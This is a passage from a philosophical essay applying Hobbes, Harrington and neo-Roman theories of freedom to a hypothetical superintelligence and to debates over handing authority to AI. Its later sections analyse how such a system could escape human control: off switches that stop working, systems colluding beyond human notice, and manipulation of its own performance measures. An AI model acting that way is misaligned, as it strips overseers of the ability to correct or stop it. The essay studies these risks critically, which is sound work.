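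This does not refute liberty as independence. The villagers live as they please only because of the giant's disposition, and Sidney would have called them unfree. But the example of the slave, on which he and Pettit both rely, gives only weak support to that conclusion when the holder has nothing but power. The theory is right that what happens to the villagers is up to the giant, but it has not shown that this matters much to them if he will never do anything.

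The two sides disagree less about what to do in practice. Kramer thinks the best way to make oppression unlikely is usually to prevent people from gaining such power. A real master who leaves his subjects alone may later give in to his appetites, lose his temper, or die and be replaced by someone harsher. A lawmaker who accepts Carter's theory would abolish slavery as quickly as one who accepts Pettit's.

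### Kolodny's proposal

Perhaps Ann's complaint is about her position rather than her freedom. In *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny (2023) argues that much of our political thinking depends on a concern to avoid standing below other people. As Wilson (2024) explains in a review of the same title, Kolodny imagines an ideal state that gives everyone all the help they are entitled to and uses force only where it is justified. Its citizens could not complain of neglect or violence, but they could still object that some people were above them, giving orders they had to obey. Kolodny infers that we have a separate claim against inferiority.

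Kolodny recognises several ways of standing below someone. One person may have power over another, have more power over third parties than the other has, or receive unearned respect and courtesy that the other does not get. *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (Kolodny 2025) gives an example that involves no power at all. Suppose a state announces harsher and more condemnatory punishments for assaults on white people than for assaults on Black people, but both deter attackers equally well. Black people are just as safe as white people, and nobody has gained any power over them, but the law still ranks them lower.

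Kolodny thinks inequalities of this kind can be made harmless by what he calls tempering factors, for example if the inequality is brief, covers only a few matters or is easy to escape. A teacher's authority over a pupil ends when the bell rings, but slavery and caste have no such limits.

Unequal power also has to enter into the relationship between the two people. As Pettit reports the theory, this can happen if the stronger person uses or endorses his power, or if the weaker person submits to it. The stronger person can endorse his power by, for instance, welcoming it or accepting gifts meant to placate him. Submitting includes fearing the power and being grateful that the stronger person does not use it.

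On Kolodny's theory, whether Ann has a complaint against her harmless master depends partly on her own state of mind. He neither uses his power nor enjoys having it. If she gives him no thought, she is not subordinate to him and has nothing to complain of, as Carter's theory also implies. But if she lies awake wondering about him, or feels that she owes him thanks, she is his inferior even though he has done nothing.

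Kolodny offers this as a better account of what republicans were trying to describe. He calls domination "an unstable amalgam" of two concerns, one about protection from invasion and the other about social hierarchy. He thinks that once we separate them, the idea of domination has nothing left to explain.

### Pettit's answer

Kolodny argues partly from language. He says that words such as "mastery" and "servitude" mean subordination to another person and have never meant exposure to another will. Pettit replies that a master is someone who has power over others and ranks above them because of it. He expects that people in servitude would complain about their master's power before they complained about his rank. He also quotes the philosopher Jake Zuehl's remark that the wrongness of slavery and caste is "heavily overdetermined", meaning there is more than enough to explain it. Zuehl's point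 counts against both sides, because a slave is both at someone's mercy and at the bottom of society, so we cannot tell from his case which of the two is the real complaint. Less familiar cases separate the two better. The recluse in the cave has power over the villagers but no rank among them, and the unequal punishments assign rank without power.

Kolodny also accuses republicans of worrying about imaginary worlds when they should attend to this one. Pettit answers by distinguishing two kinds of possibility. It may be possible *for* an existing agent to interfere with Ann, because he already has the means and needs only to decide, or it may be possible *that* some agent will one day acquire such means. Ann's master has power over her in the first way, and that is a fact about the actual world. Her neighbours might become powerful if many things changed, but they have no power over her now.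 Ann may worry about how likely either is to harm her, but only her master gives her a further reason for concern, which Pettit says remains however unlikely the harm is.

This refutes the charge that the power is imaginary, since a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. But we care about fragility only because people do drop glasses, and Pettit's distinction does not explain why Ann should care about a power that nobody will use. Pettit claims that she has a further reason for concern, but Carter and Kramer deny this, and he has not given them a new argument for it.

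His distinction does help with Simpson's objection, which Kolodny adopts, about people who might combine against someone. Pettit adds to his earlier answer that even an organised group can do only what it has a shared plan to do. Drivers who all follow the rules of the road can together avoid collisions, but those rules do not give them a plan for attacking cyclists.

Pettit then criticises Kolodny's alternative, using Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which the law gives Torvald power over his wife Nora. Suppose Torvald is full of goodwill towards her and even regrets his power. Pettit says that if subordination were the trouble, this would be enough to cure it, and Nora would have a much weaker case for changing the law. He thinks Nora could also end her subordination by refusing to submit. That would mean a wife who stayed timid had only herself to blame, a conclusion he clearly expects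 readers to dislike.

Pettit overstates this. On his own account of the theory, subordination exists if Torvald uses his power, if he endorses it, or if Nora submits to it, so both of them have to change to end it. It persists if he shows goodwill but she is still anxious or grateful, or if she defies him but he goes on giving orders. Kolodny could add that a law that places every wife under her husband also lowers Nora's standing with other people, whatever happens at home. Kolodny also need not blame Nora for fearing a man who could ruin her, since her fear may be reasonable.

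Even so, Pettit has found a real weakness. A couple who both behaved well could remove subordination from their marriage while the husband kept all his legal power. Torvald could change his mind the next morning, and Nora would have no court to go to. Someone who thinks she already had a complaint the night before will prefer Pettit's theory, while someone who thinks the complaint begins when Torvald changes will prefer Kolodny's, or will say that she lacked security the night before.

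### Unfreedom, inferiority or insecurity

Kolodny still uses the language of freedom. He describes one kind of freedom as having no master, and says that a solitary hermit has it. Sidney would have agreed, but the choice of name matters because each name goes with different conditions, which give different answers in unusual cases.

| Ann's complaint | If her master will certainly never act | If she does not know about him | If her master is a state or a company |
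|---|---|---|---|
| Unfreedom | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Inferiority | Remains only if he welcomes his power, or she fears or thanks him | Disappears | Holds only against the people who run it |
| Insecurity | Disappears | Remains if the danger is real | Remains if the danger is real |

The last column matters for absolute sovereigns because Hobbes allowed the sovereign to be an assembly. Kolodny thinks that only human beings can stand above or below one another, and that to rank a person beneath a collective body is "a kind of category mistake". Subjects of an assembly can still complain about its members, since Kolodny says that the state is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people". He thinks that officials do not stand above citizens if, among other things, they use their power only for impersonal reasons and are subject to the same decisions as everyone else.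 Pettit observes that these conditions might be constitutional rules that officials cannot escape, or only standards that they ought to meet. In the second case, officials could end the citizens' subordination just by choosing to behave well, and a neo-Roman writer would say that the citizens still had masters, though kind ones. If no human being is behind the power, as might be true of a superintelligence, its subjects cannot complain that they are inferior to anyone.

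The remedy also depends on how we name Ann's complaint. If it is insecurity, her master may keep his power as long as she has a completely reliable assurance that he will not use it. If it is inferiority, he must stop behaving as her superior and she must stop treating him as one, or the power must become brief, narrow or easy to escape. If it is unfreedom, he must lose the power or come under a check that does not depend on his goodwill.

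These remedies can require giving up other options. Suppose that Ann could get rid of her harmless master only by moving to Ben's country, where the law would forbid five things she can do now. If she wants security, she should stay, because she already has it and would lose five options for nothing. If she thinks she is unfree, she has a reason to go, and must decide how much the five options matter to her.

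## Applying Hobbes's argument to a superintelligence that leaves people alone

Suppose that a superintelligence has existed for fifty years. It can detect and stop any human act, and no state or alliance of states could resist it. It has intervened twice. In its twelfth year it disabled a laboratory where a few people were making a lethal virus, and in its thirty-first it grounded the missiles of two countries that were about to go to war. It explained neither act, and nobody knows what would make it intervene again. It has issued no laws and collects no taxes, and people still live under their own governments.

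Hobbes's definition of liberty applies to this case unchanged. The people in the laboratory lost the liberty to make their virus, and the two governments lost the liberty to fire their missiles, because something outside them stopped them from doing what they had decided to do. Nobody else has met an obstacle, so a woman who opens a bakery or changes her religion does so as freely as if the superintelligence did not exist.

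Carter and Kramer count obstacles as limits on freedom even if they would arise only when someone tried to act. If the superintelligence would stop any attempt to switch it off, they would say that everyone has been unfree to do that for fifty years, which is an important loss. They would still consider the baker free to do almost everything else.

Hobbes's view that subjects are free where the law sets no rule also applies to people living under a superintelligence. But Hobbes thought no ruler could make rules for everything, whereas a superintelligence that can watch everyone could. The baker has a wide liberty only because the superintelligence has not chosen to make rules.

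Counting interventions may also miss most of what a superintelligence does. In chapter 18 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that governing people's actions well consists in governing their opinions, and he lets the sovereign decide who may address crowds and which books may be published. A superintelligence that controlled what people read and heard could go much further and lead them to want only what it was willing to allow, so that it never had to stop anyone. By Hobbes's definition nobody would lose any liberty, just as the man loses none when a drug makes him want to stay in a room. Hobbes accepts this result in the case of God, since he thinks that God's will causes every human appetite and that people are still free. So his definition cannot distinguish a superintelligence that leaves people alone from one that has arranged what they want.

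### Whether anyone has agreed to its rule

Hobbes's king may do as he likes to his subjects because they have accepted his acts as their own. Nobody has agreed to accept the superintelligence's acts in this way. At most, some governments licensed the company that built it, without promising to obey the superintelligence.

Hobbes's account of conquest does not give the superintelligence a right to rule, because he bases a conqueror's rights on the promise of a captive whom the victor trusts enough to leave unchained. The superintelligence has asked for no promise. It leaves people unchained because they cannot hurt it, not because it trusts them, so their freedom to move about is not evidence that they promised it anything.

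In the chapter of *De Cive* on God's natural kingdom, Hobbes imagines a ruler rather like this, a man from whom no subject could hide his malice and "whom no humane power could resist". Hobbes says the man's subjects would not need to swear oaths, because the man could punish a broken promise himself. By the same reasoning, the man would have little use for the promise either.

People could still submit to the superintelligence. Hobbes says that when a group is plainly too weak to defend itself even if it unites, each member may save his life by flight or surrender, as a few soldiers surprised by an army may. Governments could also submit on their people's behalf, since when a defeated king surrenders, his subjects come to owe obedience to the victor. But surrendering means accepting someone's terms, and the superintelligence has not offered any.

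Hobbes also thought that living openly under a government's protection counts as submitting to it. This fits the case better, because the superintelligence protected people from the virus and the missiles. But people who submitted to it this way would still have no commands to obey.

In Hobbes's terms, the superintelligence may not be a ruler. He says in chapter 31 of *Leviathan* that only someone who governs by words, promising rewards and threatening punishments, can properly be said to reign. God has power over plants and stones, but they are not his subjects, because they don't understand commands. In *De Cive*, Hobbes says that a king rules "not by acting, but speaking". The superintelligence has acted twice but never spoken, so people are under its power without being its subjects.

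### Ruling by irresistible power

Chapter 31 nevertheless gives such a being a right to rule. Hobbes's argument has four steps.

1. By nature everyone has a right to everything, including a right to rule everyone else.
2. People gave this right up because they are roughly equal in strength, so that nobody could enforce it and trying to do so meant war.
3. Someone whom all the others together could not resist would have had no reason to give it up.
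4. So a being of irresistible power keeps the right to rule, and needs no covenant.

Hobbes uses this argument to explain God's authority, which he says comes from God's power and not from having created people or being kind to them. But the argument doesn't apply only to God. In *De Cive*, Hobbes first asks what would follow if "any man had so farre exceeded the rest in power", and answers that he would have kept his right to rule. A superintelligence could meet the same condition, so Hobbes's closest model for it is God rather than a king.

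A king and the superintelligence could justify harming someone in different ways. The king could say that his victim had authorised him, as Hobbes thought David could say of Uriah. Job, in the Bible, had authorised nobody. He suffered terribly although he had done nothing wrong, and when he protested, God asked where he had been when God laid the foundations of the earth. Hobbes considers this a complete answer. Altini (2013) explains that Hobbes thought God's actions are just simply because God does them, since no law or contract applies to him. Anyone the superintelligence ruined would get the answer Job got, which doesn't claim that the victim agreed.

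Byron (2021), in *Hobbes on Submission to God*, points out, however, that for Hobbes a right to rule is only a liberty. God does no wrong by commanding people, but his commands oblige only those who have submitted to him. People submit by acknowledging that God governs the world and cares what they do. Atheists do not acknowledge this, and neither do deists, who believe that God made the world and then left it alone. Hobbes calls both groups God's enemies. They have no duty to obey God, and he may do whatever he likes to them.

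Most people would relate to the superintelligence as deists relate to God. After two interventions in fifty years, they could reasonably believe that it takes no interest in their lives. By Hobbes's reasoning, they and the superintelligence would owe each other nothing. It would have a right to do anything to them only in the sense that it has never bound itself not to, which gives them no reason to welcome its rule.

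Hobbes's first step is also open to doubt. If people had duties not to harm one another before they made any agreement, nobody ever had a right to rule everyone else, and a superintelligence could not have kept such a right by being strong. Hobbes thought natural law bound David, but only because David was God's subject. A superintelligence that did not believe in God would, like an atheist, not be God's subject, so it would lack even this restraint.

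The comparison with God has limits. Hobbes says that "God has no ends", meaning that God wants nothing and gains nothing from worship. But a superintelligence might have aims of its own, and people might get in the way.

Hobbes also says in *De Cive* that if people believed God ignored human affairs, they would have no reason to love or fear him, and he would be to them "as though he were not at all". Hobbes condemned this belief because it would end worship. But the baker thinks of the superintelligence in much the same way, and this attitude is close to the view that an unused power makes no difference to the people under it.

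In the same chapter of *De Cive*, however, Hobbes says that fear can take away liberty, when a weaker person despairs of resisting a stronger one and has to yield. On that view, anyone who gives up a plan because the superintelligence would stop it has lost some liberty, even though the superintelligence has done nothing to her. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes derives God's right from his power in the same way but omits this remark, as he had to once he decided that fear and liberty are consistent. The earlier view would change the conclusion for people who want to do something the superintelligence might oppose, but not for the baker, who has given up nothing.

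### What Hobbes could assume about a king

Under Hobbes's theory, people living under the superintelligence are free, and it would do them no injustice by ending their freedom. He said much the same about kings, but he also gave reasons to expect that life under a king would be bearable and better than the alternative, and those reasons depend on human limits.

In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that people are nearly equal. Even the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others. He thinks their minds are more equal still, because prudence is only experience, which everyone gains equally in equal time. Kings are also vulnerable. Hobbes says a sovereign uses the strength his subjects confer on him, so most of a king's power is borrowed, and a man with a knife could still kill him in his sleep. The superintelligence does not depend on borrowed strength.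 It would discover any plot and defeat any alliance, and it could gain experience from millions of lives at once.

Kings also need their subjects. In chapter 19 Hobbes says that a monarch's riches, power and honour "arise only from the riches, strength, and reputation of his subjects". He argues from this that monarchy is better than rule by an assembly, because a corrupt member of an assembly may gain more from treachery or civil war than from the public's prosperity. This is his best reason for expecting a king to treat people tolerably, and it assumes that the king gets his taxes and soldiers from them. A superintelligence with its own power stations, factories and robots would gain nothing from people's prosperity. It would also gain nothing from robbing them, so it would lack one of the usual motives for oppression. Its indifference could still harm people, just as people have wiped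 out many species they had nothing against by clearing the land the animals lived on.

Wren, who defended Hobbes against Harrington, thought that only need limited a ruler. His *Considerations on Mr. Harrington's Commonwealth of Oceana* explains the supposed conditions on a king's power as prices, which a ruler pays "as cheap as he can" when he is in want and does not pay when he needs nothing.

Wren gives an example of how a ruler might stop needing his people. Columbus, he says, first offered his voyage to Henry VII of England. If Henry had accepted, the silver of Potosí would have come to England and added more than a million a year to the king's revenue. Wren suggests that this would have shifted the balance of power towards the king, even though the nobles would have owned as much land as before. He meant this as an objection to Harrington's claim that power follows land, but it also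 shows that a ruler can stop needing his people's consent without taking anything from them. Charles I called a parliament in 1640 because he was short of money, and with an income like that he might never have called it.

A superintelligence would probably depend on people at first to supply its electricity, make its chips and repair its machines. They could demand terms in return, but if Wren is right, the terms would last only as long as the dependence did. Harrington had more faith in institutions, but he too thought that they fail when one side becomes much stronger, so he wanted a law to limit estates. On either view, people who wanted to keep their terms would have to prevent the superintelligence from becoming self-sufficient.

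Hobbes's last argument for unlimited rule is that the alternative is worse. Without a common power, he says in chapter 13, there is no farming, trade or learning, and everyone lives in fear of violent death. This argument does not obviously apply to the superintelligence, because people already have governments that keep the peace at home and would still have them if it disappeared.

But Hobbes says in the same chapter that governments are in a state of war with one another, like gladiators pointing their weapons at each other. He thought people could live with this because kings protect their subjects' industry even while threatening each other. That was reasonable in 1651, but it is less reasonable when a war between two countries can kill people everywhere. If the superintelligence did prevent a nuclear war and an epidemic, Hobbes has a serious argument for preferring life under it. However,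 the argument supports letting some power control such weapons, not everything people do.

His argument would also be stronger if the alternative to one superintelligence were several rivals. In a note to *De Cive*, Hobbes says that if there were two omnipotent beings, neither would have to obey the other. He would expect such rivals to treat each other as kings do, and people could do little to protect themselves if the rivals fought. Wren's opponents could reply that powers that cannot defeat one another sometimes keep the peace, as Parliament and the crown did for long periods.

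### The artificial man

Hobbes described the state as a kind of machine. *Automaticity and the Mystery of State* recounts that *Leviathan* opens with automata, "Engines that move themselves by springs and wheeles", and then turns to a greater work of human art, the "artificial man" that is the commonwealth.

Runciman (2023) builds on this comparison in *The Handover*, arguing that modern states and corporations are artificial agents with superhuman powers that people made for their own convenience and have never been sure they could control. States and corporations have made people richer and longer-lived, but they could also destroy everyone. So, he thinks, people have already lived for centuries with something like AI. Blake Smith, reviewing the book in *Literary Review*, reports that Runciman also regards states and corporations as the best means of restraining AI. Hobbes was less friendly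 to corporations, which he described as "like worms in the entrails of a natural man" (quoted in Engelsberg Ideas' *Leviathan 2.0*).

Hobbes's theory of the state should apply fairly directly to a superintelligence if the two are similar enough. But in his introduction Hobbes says that man is both the maker of the artificial man, the state, and its matter. People would make a superintelligence, but it would not consist of people. Runciman recognises this difference, writing that states and corporations have never entirely escaped their human make-up and that thinking machines may change this.

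This difference matters because a king acts through other people, such as generals, clerks and executioners. Hobbes lets some of them refuse an order because somebody else will obey it. But if everybody refuses, the king can do nothing, so kings have to take some care to prevent that. A superintelligence could act through machines, which would not refuse. A government might reach the same position much sooner. Runciman asks what would happen if the powers of the state and the computer joined in ways that people could not control. A president whose soldiers and police were machines would still be mortal, but would need the cooperation of far fewer people than any king Hobbes knew.

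### Rulers whom their subjects cannot understand

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Rost tests this on a superintelligence with a limited task, which human institutions can override and must reauthorise from time to time. This is a milder case than the one here. Rost finds that even if the superintelligence tries to do its job, the arrangement fails four of six tests for structural reasons. The four are legitimacy, non-domination, staying within the assigned task, and resilience if something goes wrong.

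Rost's comparison with central banks shows how the failures are connected. Legislators may not follow all of a central bank's reasoning, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's head and appoint someone else. If one check is weak, the others can still work. But all of them require overseers who can judge the bank's performance, so overseers who could not judge a superintelligence's performance would lose every check at once.

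Rost considers the objection that tests taken from democratic and republican theory were bound to condemn a ruler nobody can understand, and replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions. A further reply is that Hobbes was neither a democrat nor a republican, yet several of his arguments for absolute rule also fail when applied to a superintelligence that leaves people alone.

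Rost's claim that nobody had examined the assumption of comparable minds, because it had always been true, is not quite fair to Hobbes. Hobbes stated in chapter 13 that people are nearly equal in body and mind, and explained in chapter 31 what would follow if someone were far stronger than the rest. But his argument depends less than most on subjects being able to understand their ruler, because he denies that they have any right to judge the ruler's decisions.

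Hobbes leaves subjects to judge only whether the ruler still protects them, since their duty to obey ends when the protection does. Even this would be hard to judge under a superintelligence, because people could not tell whether the two countries would have fired their missiles, or whether the superintelligence had itself provoked the quarrel. Rost points out that such a system could change the conditions against which people would measure its record, and could also influence the measurements. In any case, two interventions in fifty years would give people little evidence to judge by.

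### What the right of self-defence is worth

In chapter 14 Hobbes argues that nobody can promise away the right to resist violence, because a person gains nothing by giving it up and cannot know whether his attackers mean to kill him.

People would have a much wider right against the superintelligence. Since they have promised it nothing, they keep all the liberty that Hobbes thinks people have by nature. They may plot against it, deceive it and attack it first. They may also defend one another, which Hobbes forbids the subjects of a king to do.

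People would still have a right to resist the superintelligence, but that right would not help them once its power was irresistible. A condemned man who fights the hangman has some chance of escaping, and a king who knows that desperate men will fight has a reason not to make too many men desperate. The superintelligence would have no such reason. Hobbes says in *De Cive* that people who acknowledge God's power will see that "there is no kicking against the pricks". By the same reasoning, it would be imprudent for people to use their right to resist the superintelligence.

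The right to resist would be more useful while people could still win. By Hobbes's reasoning, engineers who built or used a switch to turn the system off would break no promise and do the system no injustice. Once the switch no longer worked, the baker would still be free, by Hobbes's definition, to do everything she does now. But if the third intervention were against her, she would have no means of exercising her right to resist it.

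## Whether a friendly superintelligence would be a master

A neo-Roman writer would say that the baker has had a master for fifty years, even if she is free by Hobbes's definition. But nobody in that story knows what the superintelligence wants, so people might object to its power only because they fear what it will do next. It is harder to say whether they could still object if it wanted them to do well and knew how to help them. AI researchers call such a system *friendly*, and some think that making a superintelligence friendly would solve the main problem it poses.

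### Sparrow's argument

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that once computers had control, people would survive at their sufferance. "If we're lucky," he said, "they might decide to keep us as pets." People who worry about this have mostly asked how to make sure that the computers would treat us kindly. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, objects to computers having such power over us at all, even if they use it kindly. His argument relies on Pettit's theory of non-domination.

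1. People are free only if nobody can interfere in their choices at will.
2. A superintelligence could interfere in anyone's choices at will, and people could not take this power away from it.
3. So people would be unfree under a superintelligence, however friendly it was.
4. People should want to be free.
5. So they should not want anyone to build a superintelligence.

Someone who hopes for a friendly superintelligence will probably resist the third step, perhaps by arguing that the superintelligence's power would not be arbitrary because it would interfere only for people's good. Sparrow answers that a dictator who acts only for people's good is still a dictator, because he can end their freedom whenever he chooses.

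The superintelligence might instead ask people what they want, listen to their debates and carry out what they decide. Sparrow thinks this has some merit but is not enough. He says that power over free people must be "hostage to reason", meaning that rulers must give reasons the people accept, and that the people must be able to stop them if the reasons fail to convince. As a last resort, citizens can overthrow a government. Even if a superintelligence gave excellent reasons every time, people who rejected them could not stop it.

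Engineers might also try to build a superintelligence that would never want to harm anyone. Sparrow replies that it could still harm people if it wanted to, so they would be free only if its design made it impossible for it to want to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a machine with such limits would count as an agent. Fixing its aims would also be dangerous, because its idea of what is good for people might differ from theirs. He admits that this case stretches republican intuitions to their limits. If a machine's design guarantees that it will never want to do something, it is not clear what it means to say that it could do it if it wanted to.

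Friendliness might even reduce people's freedom as Hobbes defines it. The giant in the cave wants nothing to do with the villagers, but a friendly superintelligence would want the baker to flourish, so it would have a reason to stop her from smoking or from marrying a man it expects to make her unhappy. For it to leave her alone, it must care about her making her own decisions as well as about her happiness, and she cannot ensure that it cares about either.

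The comparison with pets makes Sparrow's argument seem stronger than it is. Owners decide what their animals eat, whether they breed and often when they die, so people who hate the idea of being a pet may be thinking of powers that owners use all the time. Sparrow's argument would apply just as much to a superintelligence that never used such powers. He also predicts that people would pander to the superintelligence, as dogs and cats work to please the people who feed them, but people would have little reason to do so if it fed everyone anyway.

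### Luck's reply

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, but denies that people must therefore hope nobody builds one. He begins by applying Sparrow's argument to God. He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's definition, on which God is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good. Such a God would still rule people, who could neither overthrow God nor meet God as equals. Sparrow's doubt about agency does not distinguish God from a superintelligence either, because believers think of God as an agent even though God cannot want anything immoral. A person who could never want to torture a child for fun is also an agent. Luck concludes that anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should also hope that God does not exist.

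An atheist might accept this conclusion, but the seventeenth-century writers could not have. Milton called the subjects of kings slaves, but in *Paradise Lost* (1667) he gave the same complaint about God to Satan. A loyal angel answers that obedience is not servitude when the ruler is the worthiest and excels those he governs. Sidney also granted that a man of godlike virtue would have a right to rule. But if a ruler's excellence can keep obedience from being servitude, his power alone does not make his subjects slaves, and someone could claim the same exemption for a friendly superintelligence. To avoid this, a neo-Roman writer has to say that people are unfree under God too, but that their unfreedom does not matter in that case.

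Luck gives a similar answer. He rejects the premise that people should want to be free, if that means completely free, and defends this position by comparing two futures. In both, a friendly superintelligence helps people transform themselves, and they become decadent and frightened. They decide to attack any alien civilisation that might one day threaten their comfort. In the first future, the superintelligence cannot act against people's interests, and they destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the second, it can, and it stops them. Luck thinks the second future is plainly better, although people in it have a master. He concludes that people should want to be *optimally* free, meaning as free as they can be while something could still interfere with them when that is right.

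Most readers will agree about which future is better. But in the future where human beings have no master, they are the masters of everyone else. Both futures therefore contain domination, and a neo-Roman writer can prefer the one with less of it, or the one where it does less harm. The example shows that having a master may be the lesser evil, but not that nothing is lost by having one. Luck says that the benefit of interfering has to be weighed against the loss of freedom, and his example supports that claim. It does not support his further conclusion that if a friendly superintelligence were bad, the lost freedom would not be what made it bad, provided it was the right kind of dominator.

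Luck's other example is parents. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that removing all of parents' unchecked power over their children would destroy the care and intimacy that children need. But children escape that power when they grow up, and a court can take them from a cruel parent before then. People living under a superintelligence would have neither way out. Luck grants that adults are not vulnerable in the way children are, and uses the example only to show that domination is sometimes permissible.

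He also imagines advanced aliens who could interfere with human beings whenever they liked, but are so good that they would do it only when it was right. He finds it suspect to wish that no such aliens existed. But a neo-Roman writer can be glad that they exist and still wish that they had no power over her.

On Luck's account, people would have to decide whether a superintelligence was the right kind of dominator before it had power, because they could not correct a mistake afterwards. He is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind. Unlike God, a superintelligence may also exist because a few people at a company decided to build it. Everyone else would then live under the master those people had chosen, which matters to anyone who thinks government needs consent.

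### Whether Israel could depose God

Harrington thought that even God needed people's consent to govern them. In his account of ancient Israel, the lawgiver was infallible and the laws were not fit for human beings to alter, yet they became laws only when the people accepted them by covenant. The people also made God their king, and later they asked for a human king instead. God told the prophet Samuel to do as they asked, and said that they had rejected God, not Samuel. Harrington concludes that the people had the power "to depose even God himself as he was civil magistrate". He says that God rightly blamed them for ingratitude, but that a state where the people's vote counts for nothing is not a commonwealth.

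Wren finds this ridiculous. He points out in *Considerations on Mr. Harrington's Commonwealth of Oceana* that the laws the Israelites accepted included the Ten Commandments. If they were free to refuse these, he argues, so is everyone else, and Harrington has given mankind "the mighty Liberty of being free from the whole Moral Law". Wren adds that Harrington reduces God from the author of the law to its adviser.

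The joke depends on treating a moral duty and a magistrate's command as the same thing. Harrington can say that murder was wrong before anyone voted, and that the people decided only whether God should be the ruler who punished it. His phrase "as he was civil magistrate" suggests he had this distinction in mind. But Wren has found a real difficulty, because people who reject the laws of a lawgiver who never makes a mistake can only make things worse for themselves, and it is hard to see why they should want the power to do so. The same would be true of a superintelligence that always knew better. Harrington has to answer that self-government is worth something to people even when they govern badly, as it was to the Israelites who chose Saul, whose reign ended in defeat.

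Harrington's example has a further problem, which Wren does not mention. The Israelites could depose God only because God let them. When a people removes an ordinary magistrate, his officers stop obeying him and he loses his power. But God was still all-powerful after giving up the office of king, and could have taken it back at any time. So by Sidney's test the Israelites lived at God's will before, during and after their choice of Saul.

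Suppose a friendly superintelligence promised to stop governing whenever a majority voted against it, and kept its promise. People would have much more say over their lives than the baker has. But the vote would work only as long as the superintelligence chose to respect it. Sparrow would say the people still had a master. Harrington, judging by what he says about Israel, might have called them a commonwealth.

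### What a neo-Roman remedy would have to do

For Sparrow and Pettit, a remedy counts only if it would work when the superintelligence opposed it. People might have the power to contest its decisions before a body that could reverse them, to give its tasks to someone else, or to shut it down. A promise, a good character or a written list of its duties would not be enough. Ball (2026), OpenAI's head of strategic futures, begins *Introducing Intelligence Age* with James Madison's question whether "parchment barriers" are enough to hold back power. Ball asks how to restructure a free society so that it preserves individual rights and agency. Madison's solution was to give each branch of government the means and the motive to resist the others.

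Harrington's remedy is instead to let the wise advise but not command. He distinguishes power from authority, which a learned writer may have without any power. In his imaginary commonwealth of twenty men, the six wisest are "not to be commanders, but counsellors". A superintelligence could have the same role. It would propose laws, the people would accept or reject them, and human officials would carry them out.

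This would work only if intelligence were not itself a kind of power. Hobbes thought it was, or at least that a reputation for prudence was, because people let those they think wise direct them. Wren asks what would prevent the six from using their greater abilities to "circumvent the rest". He also suggests that one of the twenty might have excelled all the others in judgement, experience and courage. That man would be a natural monarch by Harrington's reasoning.

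In a group of twenty, the fourteen have some protection against this, because they can follow an argument once the six have made it and may notice when it favours the six. They could not check a superintelligence's arguments in this way. Dividing and choosing is fair only if the girl who chooses can see for herself which piece of cake is larger, because she gains nothing by choosing first if she has to ask the girl who cut it.

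An adviser would also gain power over people if they depended on it for a living. Harrington writes that "he who wants bread is his servant that will feed him", and that someone who feeds a whole people has them under his empire. On this view, a superintelligence that ran the farms and power stations would rule people even if it gave no orders. To be free, they would need some means of living that it did not control.

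An off switch has the same weakness. It would be a real check at first, if it worked whether or not the superintelligence wanted it to. But if hospitals and water supplies came to depend on the system, shutting it down would do terrible harm, and people would have less and less reason to expect anyone to do it. To keep the switch usable, they would have to maintain older ways of doing things, and so give up some of the benefits of a superintelligence. They would also have to watch whoever held the switch, since a person who alone can turn off a system that everyone needs also has a good deal of arbitrary power.

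Dividing the power among several superintelligences looks more promising. Like Wren's king among his divided guards, people might be safe among systems each far stronger than they are, if none could act without the others' agreement. But the king pays his guards and understands what they say to each other. Superintelligent systems might reach an agreement that no human could follow, or even notice, and people would then have several masters acting together.

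Builders could also limit what a superintelligence can want. Luck's example of the person who could never want to torture a child suggests that it could still be an agent. If the limit held, it would protect people better than any promise. But people would be independent only if they could inspect the limit and change it. Otherwise they would live by whatever the builders had decided was good for them, perhaps long after the builders had died.

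Several of these remedies could work against a system somewhat more capable than its overseers, just as voters and courts control experts whose work they only partly understand. The remedies become less reliable as the gap grows. Keep The Future Human says that people would certainly not control a superintelligence. The evidence doesn't justify that certainty, since nobody has tried. But if Rost is right, every remedy that needs human judges would fail once the judges could not assess the system's work. Wren thought that rulers make concessions only when they need something, so people would do best to settle the terms early. Sparrow thinks they would do better still not to build a superintelligence.

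### The dispute of November 2026

The heads of the leading AI companies argued in public in November 2026 about handing authority to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over authority to superintelligent systems. She cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI, although he had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Elon Musk repeated his view that people would become like pet Labradors.

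Amodei answered the same day. Castro (2026), in the Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported that Amodei called it absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security, and he distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what they were building. Sam Altman of OpenAI had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" earlier that month. Axios stood by its report, and Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that readers could reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supported a handover.

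A neo-Roman writer could accept Amodei's distinction. Someone who lets a car drive her to work has no master, because she can get out and take the bus. But handing over enough tasks could give her one. Mills notes that Amodei once described a possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to what they thought worth rewarding in people. Amodei suggested that the systems might derive these judgements from human values. By Harrington's rule about bread, such systems would govern the people they fed, even if no one called it governing.

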